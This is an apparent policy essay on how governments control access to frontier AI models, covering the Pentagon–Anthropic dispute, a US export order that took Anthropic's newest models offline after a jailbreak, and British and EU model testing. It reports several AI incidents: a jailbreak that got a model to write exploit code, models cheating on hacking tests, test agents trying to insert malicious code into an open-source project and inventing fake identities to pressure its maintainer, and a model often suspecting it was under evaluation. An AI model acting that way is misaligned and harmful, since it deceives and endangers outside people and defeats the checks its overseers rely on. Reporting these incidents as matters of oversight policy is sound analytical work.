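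Finally, a developer knows where its system fails. Amodei said his proposals came from knowing "how these particular models behave" and that Claude could not yet be trusted to run lethal weapons alone. The Pentagon can answer that it tests models itself, knows its own weapons and battlefields far better than Anthropic does, and can weigh Anthropic's warning without letting Anthropic decide. This argument also lapses once a model is reliable enough. The surveillance argument gets stronger as models improve, since a more capable model would make mass surveillance easier.

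The government's arguments justify ending the contract, but they are much weaker grounds for banning Claude at the Treasury or threatening every contractor that used it.

### What Anthropic could see of the war in Iran

Once Claude is running on military systems, Anthropic cannot read the prompts, change the model or shut it down. Claude Gov gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores either.

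The war with Iran began on 28 February, the day after Trump's ban. The American military chose targets with the help of Maven, a system that grew out of the project Google's employees had protested against in 2018 and is run by the software company Palantir. Maven reportedly used Claude at the time. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

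One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to press reports citing American officials, the causes were outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Both accounts could be true, because software can work as designed and still help people act faster on outdated intelligence.

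The Next Web reported in June that Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike. He also said that a human makes the final decision. If a human made that decision at Minab, the strike did not break Anthropic's rule against autonomous weapons, and winning every point in its negotiations might not have changed what happened. To learn from such a disaster, a supplier would need something Anthropic had not made a condition of the deal, such as the right, after a serious accident, to see records of how the military used its model.

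### What rivals accepted and what Anthropic kept

Hegseth told Amodei in February that he had plenty of other suppliers, none of which had raised Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of Anthropic's break with the Pentagon. By May, eight companies, including Google and xAI, had agreements for classified systems, as Harris and Cho note.

These companies did not all accept the same terms. Google's contract mentions the same two uses without giving Google a veto, and Turner thinks OpenAI's restrictions are tighter. In a leaked memo to his staff, however, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI had reportedly agreed with the Pentagon as "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor on the day it replaced his company, so his opinion deserves somewhat less weight.

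Anthropic's refusal did not stop the military from getting frontier AI. It may have encouraged the Pentagon to let rivals mention the same two uses in their contracts, but a clause does little if the supplier cannot monitor or enforce it.

The government also still wanted Anthropic's best work. In April the company offered its new Mythos model to selected organisations for defending software against attack. It briefed officials from several agencies, and Amodei had what the company called "productive and constructive" talks at the White House. Press reports cited in Lin's order say that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, began using Mythos around then. Lin took this as a sign that officials did not really believe Anthropic would sabotage its own models.

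Anthropic's bargaining power came from Mythos, for which the Pentagon had no obvious substitute in April, although it could replace Claude with other chatbots. The Commerce Department still restricted exports of Mythos 5 and another Anthropic model, Fable 5, in June.

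## The American order that cut off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic mainly affected American agencies and their contractors. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models. Anthropic could comply only by switching them off for everybody. The department lifted the order after 18 days, but allied governments had seen how quickly Washington could cut off their access to an American model.

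### From wider access to none

In April, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview, a version of Mythos, under a scheme called Project Glasswing. They soon found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. On 2 June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company extended the scheme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It had also agreed to admit ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that no EU agency had used the model before.

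A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the public and would refuse most hacking tasks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, and Anthropic disabled both models worldwide that night. On 26 June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It removed the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July.

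### How a letter to one company shut down a model worldwide

The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used an "is informed" letter. Under American export rules, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security can send such a letter to tell a single company privately that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement applies at once, whereas adding to the rules' lists of goods and technologies that need a licence usually means proposing a rule and inviting comments. The bureau had used these letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). The head of the bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that it can send them without the approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments that licence applications need (S&P Global, 2026).

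Lutnick cited a 2018 law that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and an export rule covering items that could help the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. His letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required a licence before Anthropic provided either model to any other country or any "foreign person" anywhere, and he threatened civil and criminal penalties.

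The order applied inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person on American soil as exporting it to that person's home country. If an Indian engineer in San Francisco used Fable 5, Anthropic would have been exporting it to India. A foreign person is anyone who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident, so the order also covered many of Anthropic's own employees.

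Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, and the letter gave it no time to build one. Keeping the models running for Americans would have risked a violation whenever a foreigner logged in. Lutnick seems to have expected this. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) gives a US official's account of a call that night, in which Amodei said he realised the models would have to go offline and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

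The legal theory's weak point is whether using a model counts as exporting it. Somebody who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer, not the model's trained parameters. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers it a stretch to call that a release of technology. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the bureau published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that companies have read as exempting remote use of software. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the bureau did not already have that power.

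The department could answer that a rival can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. The Harvard essay argues that a determined engineer can likewise recover source code from finished software, yet export law does not treat finished software as a deemed export. The military-intelligence rule is also a poor basis for Lutnick's order, because the rule concerns particular countries and the order covered Canadians and Japanese as well.

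Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The department dropped the controls a week later, while the case was pending. A foreign ministry therefore can't count on American courts to prevent another order like it, and even a successful lawsuit might take longer than 18 days.

### The quarrel over the flaw

Lutnick's letter did not explain what the danger was. Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the government had acted on its own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a congresswoman asked about reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had alerted the White House, Kessler said, "It wasn't based on a phone call." Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model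 then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

David Sacks, until recently the White House's AI adviser, said that officials asked Amodei to fix the problem and "Dario refused". A person briefed on Amodei's conversations told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Anthropic was happy to discuss it. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* reports that officials spent about a day trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model voluntarily, while Amodei argued that the flaw was limited. These accounts are compatible if Amodei was willing to talk but not to take the model down.

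Anthropic then tested other models on the same tasks. Several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the freely available Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit. If those results are right, this jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from other models. Anthropic was assessing its own product, but more than 80 cybersecurity leaders also signed an open letter asking the government to drop the controls, arguing that the models were only an incremental advance on rival systems. The government could reasonably worry that one way past the safeguards might lead to others, though that worry would apply to GPT-5.5 too.

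The jailbreak also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and was available only to trusted partners. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* suggests the order may have come from a suspicion that somebody in China had gained access to Mythos, though the article could not establish who or how. If so, a ban on foreign users makes more sense, but applying it to British or French users still does not.

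### What Anthropic changed, and the limits on GPT-5.6

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to work with the government. They trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects dangerous requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Requests blocked on Fable 5 now go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

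The two sides describe the negotiations differently. The official who spoke to Axios said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, and the National Security Agency rejected Anthropic's first changes as inadequate. Anthropic says the center's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. Both accounts may be accurate, because a safeguard can be strong in general and still have a hole that an agency wants closed. But Anthropic's account makes the original order look less necessary.

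Anthropic also made promises that go beyond this flaw:

- It will give the government earlier access to models that significantly advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, before a broad release.
- It will report serious jailbreaks quickly and set aside staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary security standard for the industry.

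Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would measure how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak Amazon found would score low on the first measure. A shared scale could also help keep companies reporting flaws, since they have a reason to keep reports quiet if a single one can take a product off the market for weeks.

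OpenAI faced a milder form of the same pressure. On 26 June it announced GPT-5.6 but released it only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI wrote that the government had requested this and that such a process should not become the long-term default. The testing centre ran more checks, and the Commerce Department approved a public launch, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday after a delay forced by the U.S. government*. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

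OpenAI called its limits voluntary, in contrast to the order imposed on Anthropic, as Fortune (2026) noted. They were formally voluntary, since President Trump's executive order of 2 June had asked developers to offer the government access for up to 30 days before release but did not require it. But OpenAI had just watched a competitor lose its two best products in an evening. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the executive order. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a person familiar with the matter called the result a "de-facto licensing regime". Such a delay is even harder for a foreign customer to contest than an export order, because there is no order to challenge in court.

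### What people outside the United States lost

Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts that Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it days later. The end of the controls did not immediately restore the offer. On 1 July a European Commission spokesman still hoped to intensify talks with Anthropic about joining Glasswing, and said that the EU had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. ENISA received Mythos 5 only in September, when Anthropic already had a newer version, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The EU's delay was therefore about three months.

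Nolan (2026) reports in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that Al Carns, a British member of Parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. The loss was real, but the public had been able to use Fable 5 for only three days, so few hospitals can have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's older models kept working. His complaint is more persuasive as a warning about what would happen if Washington withdrew a model that hospitals had used for two years.

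Even American companies were in an awkward position if they had foreign staff. If Anthropic had been able to restore the models for Americans alone, a firm with an office in Toronto would have had to give colleagues on the same project different tools. Rozenshtein pointed out that a control on the model itself could also keep some of Anthropic's foreign researchers from fixing the problem that worried the government. Lutnick's letter of 26 June exempted the foreign employees of Anthropic and of the organisations on his list, but only for Mythos 5.

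It is harder to say how much allied cyber defenders lost. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes their capabilities as stunted. But Anthropic said that the order did not affect its other models, which should have included the Mythos Preview that Glasswing partners had used since April. Some of the 150 new organisations may also still have been waiting to pass Anthropic's security checks. Anthropic had written on 2 June that the main difficulty was now verifying and repairing flaws rather than finding them, so an organisation with many known flaws could have spent the 18 days fixing those without a better way of finding more.

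Even so, the order worked against its own purpose. The government wanted to keep a hacking tool from its adversaries, but it took the tool from people who were using it to repair water and power systems. If Anthropic's tests are right, attackers could meanwhile use Kimi K2.7 to do everything described in Amazon's report. Chatham House adds that restrictions on foreign access shut out allied AI safety institutes and so weaken the shared evidence about what these models can do. Britain's institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

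### The British request and the "trusted partners" talks

Leaders of the Group of Seven (G7) met at Evian in France from 15 to 17 June. President Emmanuel Macron appealed to American self-interest, saying that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned of "model risk" when critical infrastructure depends on one provider. His comparison suggests using several providers, as a bank spreads its loans. That protects a country if one company fails, but it offers less protection against the American government if all the providers are American, as the limits on GPT-5.6 showed nine days after the summit.

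Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, stressed defence, since armed forces now use the most capable models in drones and cybersecurity. Britain did not get an exemption, and reports conflict on whether it asked for one. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* says that Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend lobbying the White House, and that a source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance". But Starmer's spokesman told Politico that Britain had made no such request, according to vc.ru's *Премьер-министр Великобритании запросил у США доступ к Claude Mythos и Fable* (2026), a Russian summary of the coverage. Officials may have sounded out the White House without asking formally, so both accounts could be true.

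The same summary quotes an American official who told the New York Post that exempting even G7 allies would be completely illogical. If the worry was the jailbreak, he had a point, since users in allied countries could trick Fable 5 as easily as users elsewhere. But American users could too, and export law gave the government no direct power over them. The order cut them off only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners.

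At the opening dinner, delegates also raised with Lutnick the idea that "trusted partners", either countries or companies, would keep access to the most advanced American models. Supporters argued that allies with better tools could defend themselves better against China. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* called the talks exploratory. In their joint statement, the leaders promised to study the effects of frontier AI on finance and jobs. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, found the meeting's results inconclusive.

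Since then, Washington and the companies have decided access case by case. Lutnick's letter of 26 June referred to "trusted partners", but all the organisations on his list were American, and he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, only vetted American organisations got it at first, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which relays a Financial Times report. Before that release, the White House had asked companies to withhold new models from Britain's testers until American officials had reviewed them. It reversed the restriction in October, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*.

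RUSI asks who would decide which countries count as trusted, by what published criteria, and how a country could appeal. Without answers, a trusted-partner scheme would leave allies in about the same position as now. A useful agreement would at least include a notice period, so that a hospital or an electricity company could change models before losing access to the one it uses.

### Whether allies can rely on American models

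Many European politicians concluded that they could not. The French AI and Digital Council, in *Dependence Day?* (2026), wrote that the American kill switch was "no longer a hypothesis" and called for European capacity in frontier research. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that the US government would not accept such dependence itself. On 5 June, a week before the government made Anthropic disable systems that US allies were using, a presidential memorandum told national-security agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system they relied on.

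The more reassuring interpretation is that Lutnick was trying to recall a product he thought unsafe, and used export law because it was the quickest means available. Americans lost the models too. Nobody used the order to demand a trade concession or a vote, as a government seeking to coerce others might have. Washington reversed the order in 18 days, and Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models stayed available throughout. The recall interpretation fits what Lutnick told Amodei on the first night better than a plan to punish foreigners does.

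The reversal should give allies only limited comfort. Agencies approved Anthropic's technical changes one by one, and the company, its American customers and much of the industry wanted a quick settlement. Allied governments also protested, but the official account of the reversal does not credit them with much influence. Allies got Fable 5 back quickly partly because Americans had lost it too. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationalities, it could have kept its American customers, and Washington would have felt much less pressure to settle. Since June, AI companies have had a good reason to build such checks. With them in place, a future cutoff could resemble the return of Mythos 5, when American organisations regained access first while foreign partners waited.

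For most work, an ally can protect itself fairly cheaply. Suppose a tax office gets benefits worth 100 a year from Fable 5 and would get 90 from an older model. If it loses Fable 5 for 18 days and can switch at once, it loses 10 × 18/365, or about 0.5. With no substitute, it loses 100 × 18/365, or about 5, so being ready to switch avoids nine-tenths of the loss. In June the substitute could be another American model. But Lutnick's legal theory isn't limited to new models or to one company, so a careful government would also keep an open-weight model on its own servers.

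In cyber defence, however, a second-best model is a poor substitute, and the American government has been most willing to restrict the best models. An official told Axios in June that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. A defence ministry can therefore expect to use ordinary American models most of the time, but it should plan for the strongest ones to arrive late or be withdrawn without notice.

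## British and EU checks on models built elsewhere

The June order showed allied governments that they could lose the use of an American model overnight, and they can lose the chance to examine one just as quickly. Neither Britain nor the European Union has its own company at the frontier (Britain's best-known AI lab belongs to Google), but both want to know whether the models their citizens use are dangerous. Britain examines models when developers invite it to, while the EU can legally require developers to let it examine theirs.

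### What Britain's testers do

The British government founded the AI Security Institute in 2023. Its researchers test leading models before and after release, mostly by attacking them. The researchers look for prompts that get past a model's safeguards, measure how far the model gets through a simulated cyberattack, and watch how it behaves when it works unsupervised. According to the government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, developers use the results to strengthen their safeguards, and the National Cyber Security Centre and defence scientists work closely with the institute.

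In December 2025 the AI Security Institute reported that it could get past the safeguards of every system it had tested. But according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time its staff needed to find a "universal jailbreak", one that works on almost any request, had risen from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next. Two months later the institute published an automated method for producing such jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems. In July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in all of its tests of hacking ability.

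No British law requires developers to hand over unreleased models, but companies do so under voluntary agreements. In return, experts with government knowledge of real attackers look for faults at no charge, early enough for the company to fix them. A good result from the institute is also more convincing than the company's own marketing. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos Preview for safety testing, and that security experts widely cited the findings it released six days after the announcement. Companies may also hope that cooperating will make a law seem unnecessary.

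The institute gives Britain a cheap form of independent capacity. Its American counterpart gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, which puts the British budget at about $80 million. The five American companies in Brookings' estimate expected to invest more than 8,000 times as much in 2026. Britain could not build a rival to Claude for $80 million, but it can employ people who understand Claude well enough to find its faults. If they catch half of the dangerous faults that a developer misses, half as many will reach the public in both Britain and America.

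Testers who lose access to closed models keep their skill and can still use it on models that anyone can obtain. The British and American testers published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 a week after its release. On a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into, K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, against six or seven for the strongest closed models. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) concludes from this that the ability to break into a poorly defended network unaided is no longer limited to a small group of closed models.

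### What Mythos 5 did in a British test

On 6 August 2026 the institute disclosed that one of its own tests had gone wrong. During routine work on hacking ability, agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to insert malicious code into an open-source software project and created fake online identities to press the project's maintainer into approving the code (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). The institute counted nineteen unauthorised actions across ten test runs, according to Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*.

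Neither model was on sale in the form that the institute tested. Anthropic later said that the test was deliberately run with Mythos 5's safety restrictions removed and its internet access switched on, according to Dünya's *Anthropic İngiltere’ye kapıyı kapattı*. An ordinary customer would therefore have been less likely to see this behaviour. But testers remove a model's restrictions to find out what it might do if those restrictions failed, and nobody had authorised the model to deceive a stranger.

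The incident also embarrassed the institute, because its test had affected real people who had not agreed to take part. The institute tightened the security of its test systems, and on 23 October it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack. A developer that did not want its models examined could cite this incident with some justification, because an outside tester who cannot contain a dangerous model adds to the risk.

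### How Britain lost and regained early access

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the institute. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* calls this the first time the institute had missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model. Minval Politika reports that some British officials suspected the American government had requested this, but had no confirmation.

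Anthropic was probably not punishing the institute for its disclosure, although the timing, less than four weeks afterwards, could suggest it was. In a letter to Parliament published in September, the institute said that, by Anthropic's account, no organisation outside the United States had the model (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not have it either. OpenAI, whose model had misbehaved in the same test, let the institute examine GPT-6 Astra before its release that month.

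On 24 September, Politico reported a broader restriction. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from British testers until American authorities had tested them. The companies had released those models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two days earlier. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*, quotes a senior US official's reason: "they're American companies". The official added that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, the policy might explain the treatment of Mythos 5.1, and British testers would have received GPT-6 Astra only after American authorities had tested it.

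A government has good reason to want to be the first to know about a dangerous ability in a product made on its territory, and a wait of a few days would do Britain little harm. A wait past the release date is more serious. The institute can then use only the public version, with its safeguards on, and any fault it finds will already have reached the public. Britain also could not tell how long an American review would take or what it would cover. In August, Fortune's *Baffling White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework it reviewed* (2026) reported that the administration planned to show its testing framework only to participating companies, and that participation was voluntary.

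The US administration soon reversed its position. On 11 October The Telegraph reported that American developers could again give Britain early access to their models without angering the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He had lobbied for the change and credited a recent summit with King Charles III with helping ministers and technology executives talk, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

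The new access was still in place in early December, when the institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which covers a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. But Britain still has no right to that access. Narayan himself said that a country relying on somebody else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. In a post quoted by The Next Web, he called any British AI strategy that relies on the AI Security Institute beyond the next two years "unserious". The October reversal is evidence against his view, but only about three months of his two years had passed by early December.

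### Whether a tester without rights can be frank

A tester that depends on invitations from companies has a reason to avoid displeasing them. It might soften a report, delay it until nobody is paying attention, or avoid asking for access a company would rather not give.

The British government has been discreet about its testing. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute their latest models before release. Narayan replied that the government does not give a "running commentary" on such tests, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A House of Commons committee asked in July to meet the institute and was still trying to agree a date in September, its chair complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026). The delay is weak evidence that the institute had anything to hide, since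 it may just have been busy.

The institute's publications suggest that it is not very timid. On 28 September, four days after the news of the White House request, it reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models did. It published its analysis of Mythos 5 within two weeks of the reversal. On 29 November it wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety methods will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. If the institute were mainly worried about its invitations, it would probably have chosen milder words. However, outsiders cannot know whether it dropped other findings.

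Even a frank finding does not oblige a developer to act. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* explains that developers told the Commons committee they would not release unsafe models, but each company sets its own threshold and decides whether it has met it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, lists the lack of legal powers to obtain models among ten gaps in British safeguards. The MPs want a new regulator, separate from the institute, that could pause risky training, delay a release or suspend a service.

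Keeping the institute separate from the regulator would let it continue to work cooperatively with developers. But a company that expects the institute to pass test results to the regulator will be more careful about what it shows voluntarily, so the regulator would need the power to demand access as well as to punish.

Testers will also need more from developers as models improve. In the institute's December report, the early version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96 per cent of cases. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so its good behaviour is weaker evidence that it is safe. One remedy is to examine the model's internals or earlier versions from its training, but ordinary customers have access to neither. The institute therefore depends more on developers' goodwill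 than it did when it could learn most of what it needed by asking a model questions.

### What the EU can demand

EU law already gives the European Commission, the bloc's executive, much of what the MPs want. Under the AI Act of 2024, a company that sells one of the most powerful general-purpose models in the EU must test it, reduce any serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model itself or through appointed experts, with access to the source code. It can order a company to reduce a risk, and it can restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn.

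The fines run up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with annual sales of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. Refusing the Commission access to a model is itself an offence.

These powers are unusual. Schwab and colleagues examined the laws, guidance and strategies of twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, as they stood on 30 July 2026. Sixteen covered at least three of the four subjects they looked for (risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting), but only 22 per cent of the provisions they found were legally binding. Outside the EU, none required developers by law to have their models evaluated. Almost all the testing bodies, like Britain's, could observe a danger but had no power to act on it.

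On 10 November, Australia's government announced plans to require frontier developers to allow independent evaluation and report incidents promptly, with a new regulator to enforce this. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee has since suggested that companies training their models abroad could comply through the international network of safety institutes. A British test might then count as evidence under Australian law, which would give developers a stronger reason to keep inviting the British to test their models.

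The Commission's first big cases may concern the same kind of behaviour the British institute found. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after their agents broke into other organisations. By mid-October it had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

Some lawyers think the AI Act does not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a product goes on sale. The exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, so the Commission might argue that it does not apply to an agent that got loose on the internet. The companies could reply that they never meant to test it there. If the lawyers are right, the EU can punish a company for a dangerous product but has little control over the stage at which the worst known incidents happened.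 British testers see a model before release but have no power to intervene.

The Act also covers only models that a company offers in the EU. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 only to vetted American organisations, so on a strict reading the Commission could not demand to see it. Dünya notes that Fable 5.1, which Anthropic sells much more widely, is the same underlying model with tighter safeguards, so the Commission might be able to examine Mythos indirectly by asking to examine Fable. But ENISA wanted to use Mythos to defend networks, and a right to inspect a model doesn't include a right to use it. Fines under the Act would not have got ENISA access to Mythos 5.1 in September either.

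### Whether the EU can restrict a supplier it needs

The EU depends more on American models as a group than on any one of them. Suppose the best model is worth 100 a year to European users, a rival American model is worth 90 and the best open-weight model is worth 70. If the Commission bans only the first, Europeans lose 10. If it bans both American models, they lose 30. A threat against one company is therefore much more believable than a threat against all of them. If the Commission restricted both Anthropic and OpenAI, Europeans could still use Google's models, but the Commission would find it very hard to restrict Google as well.

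A fine is easier still to impose, because nobody in Europe loses access to a model. If the developer with €50 billion of sales makes a fifth of them in the EU, the maximum fine equals less than two months of its European revenue. Leaving the market over that would be foolish, but the developer could hold back new products, as Apple did in 2024 when it delayed its AI features in the EU and blamed European competition rules. Britain's economy is about a fifth the size of the EU's, so a company would give up much less by leaving Britain, and a British law modelled on the AI Act would therefore have less force.

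Market size helps only if the rules change what companies do elsewhere, or at least what they build. Schwab and colleagues describe two views on whether EU rules do this. On one, a developer can sell the same model everywhere and simply give European customers more paperwork, so EU law changes little. On the other, the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and it is cheaper to follow them worldwide than to make a separate European version. Anthropic already sells one underlying model with two sets of safeguards, which suggests that varying safeguards by customer isn't very expensive. The EU is more likely to influence tests done during training than these safeguards, since a company does the tests once for all customers.

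The American government is a harder problem for EU enforcement than the companies are. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered unfair to American firms. The European Commission still fined Elon Musk's platform X €120 million that December under a separate law on online services. The United States responded by barring Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed that law, from entering the country. The EU can therefore punish an American company and accept retaliation, at least when the fine is small. The policy researcher Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues summarise, thinks enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile for reasons like these.

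A large market also gives no protection from an order like the one in June. Anthropic would have broken American law by keeping Fable 5 running in Europe, whatever fine Europe imposed. If Washington turned its September request into a formal order, a company would have to choose between breaking American law and staying out of any country that insisted on testing its models first. Legal rights strengthen a dependent state's position with its supplier, but they do not bind the supplier's government.

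### What a mid-sized state can afford

Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, ask what a country without a frontier developer can do about this. They review published evidence on training costs, computing power, national AI programmes and cyberattacks, and study the June order and earlier attempts to control technology. They conclude that only a handful of states can train models at the leaders' pace. The cost of a leading model has been growing by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. At those rates, a country that could just afford one today would need 16 to 150 times as much money in four years.

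Instead, they recommend six measures that a smaller state can combine:

- negotiated guarantees of access to foreign models
- control over inference, which means running models on machines the state controls even if it did not train them
- open-weight models as a hedge
- computing power and research shared with neighbouring countries
- steady development of skilled people
- continued spending on basic cybersecurity.

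Most successful intrusions still exploit ordinary failings such as unpatched software and default passwords, which a country can fix without anyone's permission. The paper also points out that much of the near-term danger comes from how organisations deploy and contain capable models. A hospital or a ministry can learn to limit what an agent can access on its network, whoever built the agent.

Judging by Kimi K3's results, open-weight models are a better hedge than many people assume, but the paper also considers them more exposed politically. The best ones are Chinese, and the Chinese government could stop further releases, for example if someone used one to attack Chinese interests.

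The paper's own evidence suggests that negotiated guarantees are the weakest of the six. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that the United States used to degrade the civilian signal of its GPS satellites, and that after this ended in 2000 it could still deny the signal in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance, because such assurances are "never fully credible". Britain is spending more on sovereign AI than on testing. A minister told the House of Lords in June that the government was putting £1.6 billion into British AI companies and hardware, against £360 million for the institute, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

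A guarantee is worth more if the stronger side would lose something by breaking it. Britain's testers give it a little leverage, because American developers would lose a free and respected check on their models. In late November Burnham offered the institute's help to AI companies and other countries, and said he would seek agreement on independent checks when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Britain's leverage could shrink quickly, because the United States would need to spend only about $70 million more a year to match the British institute's budget, and its own testers would never have to wait for an invitation from abroad.

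## The United Arab Emirates and access in exchange for alignment

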